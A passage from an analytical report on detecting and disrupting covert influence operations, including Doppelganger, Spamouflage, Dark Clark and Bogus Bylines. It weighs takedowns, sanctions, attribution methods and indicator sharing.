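| Each has an even chance of catching every account or none | Nothing 97% of the time, all 1,000 accounts 3% of the time |

In the second case, each check would still catch half of the original accounts if it ran alone. But the careful accounts that pass one check are likely to pass the others, and nearly all the survivors are careful. A sixth check would help a platform more if it caught careful accounts rather than careless ones.

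The last case most resembles an intrusion. The accounts share something, such as a connection or an administrator, so a platform that finds one can remove them all. The average is still 31, but usually nothing remains. Investigators who link accounts to one another before removing them therefore recover some of the kill chain's advantage.

A campaign's reach can depend heavily on whether one large account survives. Suppose one of the 1,000 accounts has 100,000 followers, about half the campaign's audience, and the others have 100 each. If five independent checks together remove about 97% of the accounts, the campaign will usually be left with about 31 small accounts and 3,100 followers. But there is about a 3% chance that the large account also survives, which would leave the campaign with over 103,000 followers. The real chance may be much higher, because the operator will probably take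 the most care over that account. Checks for fake accounts also won't catch a celebrity who shares one of the campaign's posts, because the celebrity's account is real.

### Reuse and cheap replacement

An operator would have to start with 32,000 accounts to have 1,000 left after the five independent checks. The University of Cambridge researchers found that verifying an account with an American phone number cost $0.26 on average, so verifying all 32,000 would cost $8,320. That would be a nuisance for a hobbyist but only 1.4% of the largest annual budget that Rybar proposed for its African campaigns. Phone numbers are only one of the costs, but such low prices give operators little reason to reuse accounts.

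Influence operators often reuse staff and methods. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned to ChatGPT a year after OpenAI exposed it. OpenAI thought it looked like the work of a marketing company, which would have a commercial reason to keep the same staff and methods. But the operators had also used other companies' AI tools to make YouTube videos, so recognising them did not let OpenAI stop all of their work.

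A front organisation takes longer to replace than an account because it needs a history and a reputation. The International Burke Institute's website was registered in February 2025, and Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that it published nothing before October. Fortune also found that the site's list of experts included people who had died before the Institute existed, such as Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that the list included at least three current and former Council experts who had never heard of the Institute. The site named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. According to Meta, the operators also tried to place invented papers by invented authors on genuine academic hosting sites.

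The Institute's official accounts had few subscribers, although the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI considered this infrastructure more significant than the audience because the operators could have expanded it later. Losing the Institute would therefore have hurt them more than losing a few hundred accounts.

However, no single company could take the Institute away from the Russian operators. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT users and shared information with Meta, which then acted against related activity on Facebook and Instagram. On 3 September, more than a week after OpenAI published its findings, the Institute's website was still online and new posts were still appearing. The Institute rejected the charge that it was not a legitimate think tank. A handful of real people in Israel also appeared to have represented it at conferences and in article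 submissions, and OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the Russian operators.

Hired contributors are also harder to replace than accounts, but they leave less for investigators to find. A freelance writer brings a real name, a writing style and years of honest activity. If an operator hires a different writer for each project, a platform may find nothing linking them, even though the operator reuses the same payroll and working methods.

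### Honest traces in dishonest campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two campaigns in which honest people did much of the visible work.

The first is Dark Clark, which OpenAI rated Category Five on the Breakout Scale. Antoniuk reports that its Social Research Center presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America and on the Indian diaspora there. The Russian operators used the name Mia Clark to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. Lautman writes that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the Center. The researchers apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, so a platform that investigated their accounts would probably have found real people sharing work they believed in.

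Dark Clark's most successful known deception began with emails. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Lima in May 2026 and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says a Peruvian outlet covered one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning professed Bandera supporters from entering the country.

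The operators took credit for things they had not done, so their own reports are poor evidence. The news stories are better evidence that the hoax worked, but they don't show how many schools followed the instructions. A social platform could have seen people sharing the stories, but this would have looked like any other argument about the news. The plainly deceptive part was the false email address, which only the schools and email providers could have noticed.

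The second campaign, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. Its Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write to editors. The articles OpenAI found appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. NPR reports that Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists and later removed their author pages. Another persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without an editor's review.

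Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have had much more trouble writing convincingly enough for such outlets. AI has therefore removed the clumsy English that editors could once have noticed. When a real outlet shares one of these articles on its Facebook page, the post looks to Facebook like a publisher promoting its own content. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers.

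The same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew little engagement. OpenAI rated the comments Category Two and the articles Category Four, so the comments spread least, though a social platform could have detected them most easily. OpenAI sees a similar pattern across the 30 operations it has exposed, in which those that got into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is partly true by definition if reach means a Breakout Scale rating, since a campaign earns a Four by getting into mainstream media. But it still suggests that platforms see the less successful campaigns most clearly.

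The table uses Nimmo and Hutchins's phases to compare the two October cases with the Burke Institute. The middle column is a judgement about what a platform could have noticed, not a record of what any platform noticed.

| Campaign | Earliest phase at which a social platform could have noticed it | What happened outside the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Engagement, when false videos and recordings circulated | Paying researchers, emailing schools |
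| Bogus Bylines | Acquiring and disguising assets, for the commenting accounts only | Writing articles, pitching to editors |
| International Burke Institute | Acquiring and disguising assets, when supposed ordinary users appeared | Copying articles, listing experts without permission |

Dark Clark gave platforms the least to detect. CyberScoop describes a TikTok video from March that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. TikTok might have found the video suspicious, but such a rumour looks much the same whether a Russian operator or an angry Ecuadorian made it up.

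The Burke Institute was the easiest of the three to find from social media, and OpenAI's investigation started with AI-generated posts. Some came from accounts that posed as ordinary people and mainly posted the Institute's articles. The Institute's Substack account also replied to other users on many subjects and usually asked them to follow it. An enthusiastic intern at a real think tank might do the same, so a platform would have needed to look at the website as well.

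AI developers have a similar problem. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that much of the threat activity it sees involves "gray zone" requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, which may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Dark Clark's operators, for example, mainly asked for help with internal reports.

All three campaigns left traces that are hard to explain innocently. Between them, they impersonated education authorities, invented seven journalists and claimed to have recruited dead scholars. These traces were mostly in places that social platforms don't monitor, such as a school's inbox or a think tank's staff page. Head teachers, editors and the experts themselves were best placed to check them. If editors had asked new contributors for a video call, Bogus Bylines would have been harder to run, though the Burke Institute's promoters already had AI-generated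 videos of people talking to the camera.

### Persuasion comes after the last phase

An intruder's last step leaves evidence on the victim's computers if someone has kept the right logs. An influence operator aims to change what people think or do, and that change happens in the audience. None of Nimmo and Hutchins's ten phases covers this change, and the last phase is about the operation's survival. A platform can count views and replies, but it has no record of whether people changed their minds. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it remains an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

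An influence campaign's effect is hard to measure, partly because campaigns often promote beliefs that people already hold. The Chinese campaign against American data centres, for example, played on existing worries, and OpenAI saw no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. If it had spread and opposition to data centres had risen, researchers would still have had to separate the campaign's effect from that of people's electricity bills.

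A defender doesn't need to measure persuasion if a platform removes a post before anyone reads it, just as nobody loses data to a blocked email. Influence campaigns differ from intrusions once people have read the material, because removing the operators' accounts doesn't remove what others have repeated. The Polish politician's suggestion, for example, doesn't depend on any account that the Russians control. Exposing a persona may not remove its articles either. After journalists exposed Alice Donovan, a persona run by Russian military intelligence, the operators took exposed personas' bylines off their own websites but left the articles up.

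Operators can use a takedown to persuade people. Shortly before the 2018 American midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency lost about 100 Instagram accounts. It then falsely claimed that these were only a small part of its network and that it had already decided the result. Nimmo and Hutchins call this "perception hacking" and report that people ridiculed the claim. The claim might have been more believable if the company announcing the takedown had exaggerated the campaign's power.

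### Disagreement about harm

Companies with very different politics can agree that a backdoor doesn't belong on their computers, but they may disagree about whether a covert political campaign is acceptable. Nimmo and Hutchins's definition of harm covers deception and fraud, physical danger, breaches of privacy, silencing people and promoting crime. For many influence campaigns, the case for harm rests mainly on deception, and people disagree about how much deception is normal in politics.

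Many people would call Dark Clark's secret funding of researchers malicious. Obsolete, a publication that covers the AI industry, reports that Build American AI, an American "dark money" group (one that doesn't disclose its donors), offered the journalist Taylor Lorenz money to spread a message about the dangers of Chinese AI. She exposed the campaign in WIRED instead. If a writer accepted such an offer without disclosing it, readers would see a real person expressing an opinion that somebody else had paid for. Unlike Dark Clark's researchers, the writer would know about the arrangement. People would disagree about whether this was advertising or manipulation.

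The Hanover Institute and the Burke Institute were both false fronts, but one served Israel's government and the other promoted a favourable view of Russia. People who sympathise with one of these governments may find its institute less objectionable, and Americans may feel the same way about the news sites linked to the Pentagon. A platform can reply that it judges behaviour and would treat all of these alike. This is a good rule, but outsiders can check whether a platform follows it only if they know which cases it investigated and then left alone.

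The European Union's definition of foreign information manipulation and interference covers only activity that involves foreign actors. EU DisinfoLab, a research group, treats this as a strict requirement in its guide to classifying incidents, so the same activity by a domestic party would not count. The group also describes most such activity as "awful but lawful", so a company that removes it is usually enforcing its own rules, without a court finding that anyone broke the law.

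### The free-expression objection

Honest people sometimes need to hide their identities, as influence operators do. Malkamäki and colleagues write that this can be necessary and legitimate, for instance under a totalitarian regime. They distinguish it from misrepresentation, which requires pretending to be somebody else.

The distinction helps with an account that has no name. It is less useful for a dissident who invents an ordinary name and borrows a photograph because a nameless account would attract the police. The dissident is pretending to be somebody else, for a reason the platform can't see and the dissident may be unable to explain safely. Requiring a phone number or identity document would keep out some operators, but it would also create a record that a government could demand or steal.

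Removing a front organisation can silence people who did nothing wrong. The Social Research Center's employees apparently did their research in good faith, and readers might have found it useful even if they had known who paid for it. A platform could leave such work up with a label that names the sponsor, which would correct the deception but still give the sponsor some of what it paid for. Naming the sponsor would not work for the fake recordings, because they are deceptive whoever publishes them.

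Leaving covert campaigns alone also harms free expression. The Chinese operators who filed complaints against dissidents were trying to stop them from speaking, and Nimmo and Hutchins include silencing people in their definition of harm. A platform therefore can't protect speech just by removing less. It has to decide how sure to be before acting, because a detector that correctly identifies most campaign accounts can still flag many innocent people.

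### Grading certainty

A blocked file either matches a known backdoor or doesn't. Investigators of influence campaigns seldom have such a test, because a trace that an operator can't easily change is often one that honest users share. Malkamäki and colleagues consider it usually impossible to verify intent directly, so they recommend accumulating evidence on four questions:

- Is the content misleading or careless about evidence?
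- Are the accounts inauthentic?
- Are they coordinating?
- Does the activity lack a disclosure that would let users understand it?

In their view, a yes to only one of the first three questions is unlikely to indicate a deliberate campaign. A conspiracy theorist may post false science under a real name, people may open second accounts to parody a rich man, and crowds may react together to divisive news. The evidence for a campaign is much stronger if such distortions occur together with concealment.

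EU DisinfoLab's guide uses three grades of certainty. *Low* means there is no evidence to prove that an incident belongs to a foreign operation. *Medium* means most of the conditions are met and investigators strongly suspect an operation but can't prove it. *High* means they have evidence for every condition. Investigators separately assess whether the incident is part of a larger campaign, and they can revise that assessment as they learn more. The guide also warns that "endorsement is not attribution", meaning that liking or sharing a post doesn't prove that somebody belongs to the operation.

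The conditions for the grades include how far the material spread, so on a strict reading a thoroughly documented campaign that nobody read could not receive the highest grade. This confuses how certain investigators are with how much the campaign mattered. The grades also have no error rates, so nobody can say how often a "high" grade is wrong.

Grades are more informative when investigators apply them to separate claims. For the Burke Institute, a reasonable set might be:

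| Claim | Main evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The website misrepresents its experts and research | 34 of 36 sampled articles were copies; listed experts had never heard of it | High |
| ChatGPT users in Russia promoted it covertly | OpenAI's account records, which outsiders can't check; instructions to hide signs of Russian | Medium to high |
| Its representatives in Israel knew about the Russian operators | None published | Low |
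| It changed readers' opinions | None published | Low |

Calling the whole Institute "a Russian influence campaign" would hide these differences. A platform still has to decide what to do with each account, but it can require more certainty before imposing penalties that are harder to undo. It could remove the accounts posing as ordinary readers, label links to the website, and leave the people in Israel alone unless it found evidence that they had taken part in the deception.

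## Whether detection by these frameworks stops campaigns

In August 2022, German journalists reported on Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitates European news sites. Since then, Meta has removed thousands of its accounts, American prosecutors and international arbitrators have taken away some of its domains, and several governments have sanctioned the companies behind it. Researchers found it still active in March 2026.

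When a network returns after a takedown, it looks like a failure to stop the campaign, but that judgment depends partly on how much evidence analysts require to treat the returning network as the same campaign. Analysts who link networks on slight evidence will see one campaign that survives every takedown, while those who require very strong evidence may see several campaigns, each of which ended at its first takedown.

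### Recognising a returning campaign

Under Nimmo and Hutchins's rule, an operation is new only if it changes most of its procedures for acquiring and disguising assets. Analysts may disagree about whether most procedures have changed, because they can list them in more or less detail. For example, an operator might keep buying domains that imitate newspapers but use a new registrar, payment method and domain ending. One analyst might record this as a single unchanged procedure and another as three changed ones.

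*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) offers a more formal way to group attacks on computer networks. It describes each event in an intrusion as an *adversary* using a *capability*, such as malware, over some *infrastructure*, such as a server, against a *victim*. These four features are the corners of the diamond, and an analyst who knows one can use it to look for the others, for example by searching for other victims attacked through the same server.

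To group events, analysts first state their question, because finding attacks by the same group takes different evidence from finding malware by the same author. They then choose which features to compare and give each a weight above 0 and up to 1. A trace that recurs across intrusions, which Lockheed Martin's team called a key indicator, would get a high weight. In one illustration, analysts look for attacks that follow the same three steps and share an IP address and a malware hash. They sort 17 events and sequences of events into three groups and leave three unassigned. Caltagirone and colleagues consider the steps especially useful against attackers who often replace their servers and tools but keep their routine, which is consistent with the Pyramid of Pain.

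They also warn about false merges, in which an analyst may group two unrelated attackers because they use the same public tool or rent space from the same hosting company. Once an unrelated event is in a group, more unrelated events match the group because they share that event's features. The risk of error grows quickly with the number of links. If five links join six networks in a chain, and each link independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%.

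Recorded Future's *The Diamond Model for Influence Operations Analysis* replaces the original model's adversary with an "influencer" and its victim with an audience, and puts narrative in the middle. This version is useful for describing a campaign, but narrative is poor evidence for linking two campaigns because operators copy one another's stories.

French and EU analysts use a different concept, the *information manipulation set*, from VIGINUM, the French government's agency against foreign digital interference. EU DisinfoLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026) defines it as a set of behaviours, tools and tactics that probably belong to one actor. EUvsDisinfo, an EU website about Russian disinformation, compares it to a "digital fingerprint". Analysts can define a set before they know which actor it belongs to. An actor uses a set to run campaigns, and each campaign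 consists of smaller incidents.

One actor can also run several sets. EU DisinfoLab and its partners identified five in Russian operations against European audiences, and the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company behind Doppelganger, runs three of them. Doppelganger imitates real news outlets, Media Brands/RRN publishes under invented ones, and Undercut relies on video. Using separate names avoids the old habit of calling nearly everything Doppelganger, which led to duplicate reports and exaggerated its size. But judging a response to the agency requires counting all three sets, because if the agency moved staff from imitation websites to videos, Doppelganger would shrink while the agency's total output stayed the same.

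### Two overlaps in the June 2026 cases

When OpenAI exposed the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign in June 2026, it had to decide whether the campaign belonged with two other groups of accounts.

| Other accounts | What they had in common with "Tech and Tariffs" | OpenAI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| X accounts falsely claiming that their ChatGPT data had been exposed | Repeated interactions, including reposts; both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours | Probably the same network |
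| "Nine-emdash Line", a Chinese operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2025 | One account posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that the older operation had shared | Not enough to establish a connection |

OpenAI's models did not appear to have written any of the first group's posts about exposed data, so OpenAI had no prompts to examine and relied on how the accounts interacted. It also checked every account that had quoted the unrelated post, and all of them appeared inauthentic. If ordinary users had quoted it too, the timing would have been much weaker evidence.

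The images that showed Marcos taking drugs might have reached the second campaign because the same people ran both operations, because one client supplied two contractors, or because somebody copied the images from X. OpenAI said that the overlap reinforced its impression of a "nexus of activity" on X that amplifies Chinese influence efforts, which is a much weaker claim than saying that the two operations were one.

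A shared target is also weak evidence that two campaigns have the same operators, because many Chinese government bodies could want to discredit the same dissident. The operators of the other June campaign, "Data Center Bandwagon", tried to harass the dissident Li Ying, whom the Takaichi campaign's operators had also attacked. OpenAI thought the Bandwagon operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients, but it linked the Takaichi user to law enforcement.

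OpenAI also compared "Tech and Tariffs" with the Chinese operation Spamouflage. In 2022, Spamouflage's fake accounts attacked the Australian company Lynas Rare Earths over a planned plant in Texas, and later two other mining companies. "Tech and Tariffs" also targeted a foreign company, OpenAI, in an industry that matters to Beijing. OpenAI said the tactics were similar but did not say that the same people were responsible. In the Diamond Model's terms, the two campaigns had similar capabilities and victims but no known shared infrastructure.

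### Doppelganger after repeated removals

Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022) named the operation in *Doppelganger*. They found clones of at least 17 media outlets, including *Bild* and *The Guardian*, on dozens of lookalike domains. EU DisinfoLab's researchers have kept updating their *Doppelganger Hub* (2022), which records much of what happened next.

| Date | Response | What followed |
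|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Public exposure; Meta removes accounts and blocks domains | New domains that redirected readers to the fake sites |
| July 2023 | EU sanctions on seven people and five organisations | More web addresses and advertisements |
| March 2024 | US sanctions on the Social Design Agency, its partner Structura and two of their leaders | Activity on X and Facebook in June |
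| May to August 2024 | Meta removes over 5,000 accounts and Pages and publishes more than 6,000 indicators | Posts still on X in November |
| September 2024 | The US Justice Department seizes 32 domains | Some of the same site names under new endings |
| May to November 2025 | Sanctions on the hosting companies Stark Industries and Aeza | Stark's resources move to new companies |

The operators changed how they reached people more than what they published. They bought advertisements through thousands of Facebook Pages, many of which they abandoned after one advertisement. They added chains of redirects to get around Meta's blocks and hid pages from visitors outside the target country. They also used a cloaking service, which shows a platform's reviewers something different from what readers see. *Fool Me Once* (Terroille, Lesser and colleagues) found the operation on X and Facebook in June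 2024, three months after the American sanctions. That November, the German research group CeMAS (2024) complained that X had not responded consistently to reports of the posts.

DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) found that after the American seizures, several sites kept their names and changed only the ending of their addresses. RRN, the operation's main news brand, moved from .media to .so. The operators registered most of the dataset's 48 domains in two bursts, in mid-2022 and September 2024. The second burst may have been an effort to replace lost domains, but it also came shortly before an American election. DomainTools sells data about domains, and the 48 are a small share of those the operation has used, so the dataset is better evidence that the operation survived than of its present size.

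The blocked domains were probably cheap to replace. About 96% of Meta's published indicators, or roughly 5,800, were redirection domains. If each cost $10, replacing them all would cost about $58,000, a little over half of the around $105,000 that Meta estimated the operation had spent on advertisements by September 2022. Staff time, hosting and cloaking would add to the bill, but a government could easily pay it.

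Qurium (2024), a Swedish organisation that investigates online infrastructure, estimated that the operation used only about 50 intermediary domains for every 1,000 front domains, the ones that appear in posts. If traffic is spread evenly, blocking one intermediary cuts off 20 front domains. But an intermediary is also a domain, so the operators can replace it once they notice the loss.

Miguel, Sessa and Alaphilippe (2024), of EU DisinfoLab, thought domain registries, which control the domain endings, were the most effective partners against imitation sites. Newspapers have recovered imitation domains through legal procedures, but slowly. *Süddeutsche Zeitung* began a case in September 2022 and had recovered one domain by November, by which time the operators had bought dozens. A registry that refused such names at registration would hinder the operators earlier, although they could switch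 to a less careful registry.

Hosting companies are harder to replace than domains, but they can reorganise. CORRECTIV's *Hacks and Propaganda* linked Stark Industries, a hosting company run by two brothers, to Doppelganger. After the EU sanctioned Stark in May 2025, KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) reported that its resources had moved to new companies. A phone number from the brothers' original business helped investigators connect one of the new companies to that business. Phone numbers are near the bottom of the Pyramid of Pain because they are easy to change, but they are still useful indicators when operators keep using them.

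The United States sanctioned Aeza, another of Doppelganger's hosts, in July 2025, and Britain and Australia followed in November. In December, Vejnbender (2025) noted in *From Darknet to Disinfo* that the EU had taken no action, although Aeza had operated servers in Europe.

By Nimmo and Hutchins's rule, Doppelganger is probably still the same operation. It has added ways to hide its sites, but it continues to acquire imitation domains and disguise them as familiar newspapers. Detection therefore worked for years, but defenders failed to deny the operators what they needed, which required action by registrars, hosts, advertising companies and governments as well as platforms.

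### Spamouflage and the value of a lost account

Spamouflage is a useful comparison because many of its accounts had little audience to lose. In August 2023, Meta removed about 7,700 of its Facebook accounts and more than 900 Pages. Meta linked Spamouflage to more than 50 sites and apps and called it the largest known cross-platform covert influence operation, but it had rarely reached real people. Its operators were easy to recognise by habits such as posting the same material everywhere, and they kept those habits after losing accounts.

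The operation also tried new approaches. In April 2024, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue described accounts that posed as American supporters of Donald Trump, and a few of them drew more attention than the operation's posts usually did. Under the earlier rule, adding some personas that were more convincing would not make this a new operation, as long as most of its procedures stayed the same.

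Takedowns may have limited Spamouflage's reach even though the operation survived. An operator loses very little by replacing an account that nobody follows, but the new account also starts with no audience. Repeated removals may have kept the operation from building an audience, or its posts may have been too dull to attract one anyway. The number of accounts removed isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

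Spamouflage's record after 2024 is also harder to follow, partly because so many Chinese contractors and government bodies do similar work. If analysts labelled every crude Chinese campaign "Spamouflage", the operation would look indestructible.

### What takedowns, sanctions and exposure change

*Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), written for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, reviews English-language work since 2016. Colley separates *tactical* disruption, which limits the spread of material, from *strategic* disruption, which punishes the people behind it. He concludes that disruption can reduce short-term spread and raise operators' costs, but that the evidence that it deters them remains weak.

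Four possible effects need separate measures:

| Effect | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer accounts | Over 5,000 Doppelganger accounts and Pages removed in about three months | Does not count replacements |
| Higher costs for operators | New domains, redirects, cloaking and hosts | Few figures for what operators spent |
| Less reach | Fewer visits to the Russian broadcaster RT after an EU ban | An openly Russian outlet; no comparison group |
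| Less persuasion | None from removals or sanctions in Colley's review | Views and clicks do not measure beliefs |

The number of removed accounts is the easiest measure of success to obtain and the least informative. If a Doppelganger Page had already run its only advertisement, removing it took nothing from the operators. Colley notes that most engagement with a post comes within a few hours, so a removal weeks later reduces the number of accounts but hardly changes how many people saw the material. He compares this measure to the American army's counts of enemy dead in Vietnam.

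The burden on operators is more informative, but they can respond to a new burden by working harder. Miguel and colleagues assessed the response to Doppelganger in May 2024 on five criteria, including deterrence and the effect on the operators' capabilities. They found that takedowns and sanctions had slowed production, and called the results "slowdowns rather than shutdowns". But they reported that some measures had sped up the creation of new assets. They judged this from a timeline, without a comparison group. They also noted that exposing campaigns requires staff time and legal fees from defenders, and sometimes puts researchers in danger.

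The EU's ban on RT in March 2022 provides some of the clearest figures on reach. Colley reports that visits to RT's site from search engines immediately fell by 100% and visits from social media by 70%, but worldwide traffic fell by only 18%. Readers outside Europe and those who went straight to the site probably account for much of the difference. These before-and-after figures don't isolate the ban's effect, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine only days earlier would have changed demand for Russian news anyway. RT then recovered some access through mirror sites and other people's YouTube channels.

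Facebook claimed in 2018 that it cut engagement with posts by 80% by showing them to fewer people after fact-checkers had labelled them false. But this applies only to individual false posts, and a covert campaign can publish true ones, as the campaign against data centres did. Engagement with well-known influencers also fell markedly after platforms removed them in 2020, but a covert operator can return under another name more easily than a celebrity can.

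Bavarian intelligence obtained click data from two of Doppelganger's servers for May 2023 to July 2024. The data show 828,842 clicks across 7,983 "campaigns" (separate promotions of links), an average of about 104 each. Most of this period came after the EU sanctions, so the sanctions didn't stop people from reaching the sites. The data don't cover a comparable period before the sanctions, so it is unknown whether there would have been more clicks without them. The data also leave out the operation's other servers, and a click does not mean that a person read or believed an article.

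Persuasion is even harder to measure. Rogers, Koronska and colleagues (2025), in *Disinformation Impact and Platform Algorithm Assessments*, found that existing frameworks for measuring disinformation differ in whether they focus on reach, offline behaviour or changes in attitude. Most rely on quantities such as views because these are easier to standardise. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* points out that Russia runs several operations at once with different methods and targets. Even if British opinion changed after a Doppelganger takedown, researchers would have to separate the takedown's effect from the effects of the other operations.

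The effect of sanctions also depends on enforcement. EU DisinfoLab found that the Social Design Agency could use services in the EU despite an asset freeze. Colley lists cloaking in Germany, hosting in the Netherlands, advertising in Ireland and online intermediaries in Estonia. Companies may not know that a customer is acting for a sanctioned firm, and no single authority checks all of them. The agency's survival is therefore weak evidence of what fully enforced sanctions would do.

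Criminal cases can do more damage when an operation depends on people or assets that prosecutors can reach. In 2024, American prosecutors accused two RT employees of secretly sending about $10 million to Tenet Media, a company that published political videos in the United States. The company closed, and YouTube removed its channel, which had 316,000 subscribers. RT would have had trouble replacing that audience, although it could still fund someone else.

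Exposure by itself can warn readers and justify sanctions, but it can also give an obscure campaign an audience. Colley thinks Doppelganger and Spamouflage probably received more attention than their impact warranted. EU DisinfoLab cautions that Russian operators use exaggerated coverage to promote their own success. An agency that runs such campaigns and has to justify its budget may welcome a Western report that describes it as dangerous, even if it loses some domains as a result.

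### Sharing indicators between organisations

Meta published its Doppelganger indicators on GitHub so that anyone could block the domains or search for them. OpenAI more often contacts particular companies, as it did when it told Meta about the International Burke Institute. Governments exchange warnings through the EU's Rapid Alert System, which dates from 2018, and the G7's Rapid Response Mechanism. Organisations that study foreign campaigns share information in a similar way through a centre founded in 2023.

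EU DisinfoLab proposes that platforms also tag their takedown records with the relevant information manipulation set. If two companies tagged removals "Undercut", a researcher could combine their records and see whether the operation had moved from one platform to the other. Each tag should come with the evidence for it and a level of confidence. Otherwise, if one company mistakenly treated two operations as one, the mistake could spread to every other company's records, the compounding error that Caltagirone and colleagues describe.

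Privacy law restricts the sharing of some indicators much more than others. A domain name usually identifies a website, so companies can publish it. An email address, phone number or IP address may identify a person. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis to share such data and should share only what it needs to. Preventing fraud and protecting security can justify sharing, but the company has to weigh this against the rights of the people identified, some of whom may be innocent.

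American law also treats data differently depending on its type and who receives it. The Stored Communications Act generally stops communications providers from voluntarily disclosing the contents of private messages. It also restricts what account records they can give the government without legal process, with exceptions for emergencies. Hashing personal data gives only partial protection. Two companies can compare hashed phone numbers without exchanging the numbers themselves, but there are so few possible phone numbers that a computer can hash them all and look for matches.

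The easiest indicators to share are often the easiest for operators to replace. Meta could publish thousands of redirection domains, but the account histories and shared connections that might identify the next set of accounts are mostly private. Companies can partly solve this by telling each other what behavior to look for, such as new Pages that run a single advertisement and then become inactive, without naming any user.

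In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed cases, and Meta has continued to act on leads from other companies. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, published its annual findings in its *4th Threat Report*. VIGINUM and the German foreign ministry contributed to EU DisinfoLab's January report. The American government has withdrawn from much of this work. In 2025, it disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and closed the State Department office that tracked foreign campaigns. That office's predecessor had exposed the Social Design Agency's work in Latin America in 2023.

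Colley found evidence from case studies and expert testimony that cooperation improves responses, but little quantitative evidence. More sharing does not always speed up responses. Some practitioners told researchers that attending several inter-agency groups took up resources and slowed them down.

### Testing whether the frameworks help

Neither the evidence above nor Colley's review includes a comparison between teams that use a kill chain or the Pyramid of Pain and teams that don't. The review also leaves open whether analysts can consistently match a recorded technique to the right response. The Doppelganger campaign can't show whether the frameworks make a difference, because journalists reported it before the specialists did and investigators have since tracked it using many different methods.

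A fair test would randomly assign investigators to two groups with the same data, tools and hours. One group would use the frameworks to decide where to look and what to block, and the other would work as it normally does. Both groups would need equal training time, or any difference might come from the extra training. The organisers could plant invented campaigns in a closed copy of real platform data, as TeleTwin did for Telegram. The data should also include honest fan clubs and protest groups to measure false alarms.

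A test of whether the frameworks improve detection would need about 170 campaigns in each group if ordinary investigators found 50% of the planted campaigns and those using the frameworks found 65%. That number would give the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, assuming each result is independent. OpenAI has exposed only 30 influence operations, so real cases alone would not be enough.

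This would show whether the frameworks help teams find campaigns, but not whether finding them stops the operators. To test that, a platform could randomly choose which equally urgent cases to handle first, since its investigators can't deal with every suspected network at once. It could then compare networks it had removed with similar ones still waiting. The experiment would have to exclude networks that could incite violence or endanger someone.

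The platform would need to follow both sets for months and record:

- how many days pass before the operator returns to its earlier reach, on any platform
- how many real people see the material in total
- what the operator spends for every thousand genuine views
- how many innocent users lose accounts or reach
- whether surveys find any difference in beliefs between audiences

The operator's spending would be the hardest to obtain, but leaks sometimes reveal it. In *Influence by Design*, Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025) used thousands of leaked files from the Social Design Agency to study its work under sanctions. Researchers could compare records like these with the dates of takedowns.

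The researchers would also have to choose their rule for recognising a returning campaign before the experiment began, and apply it without knowing which networks the platform had removed first. If they chose the rule afterwards, it could be so strict that every replacement counted as a new campaign, which would make the takedowns look completely successful.
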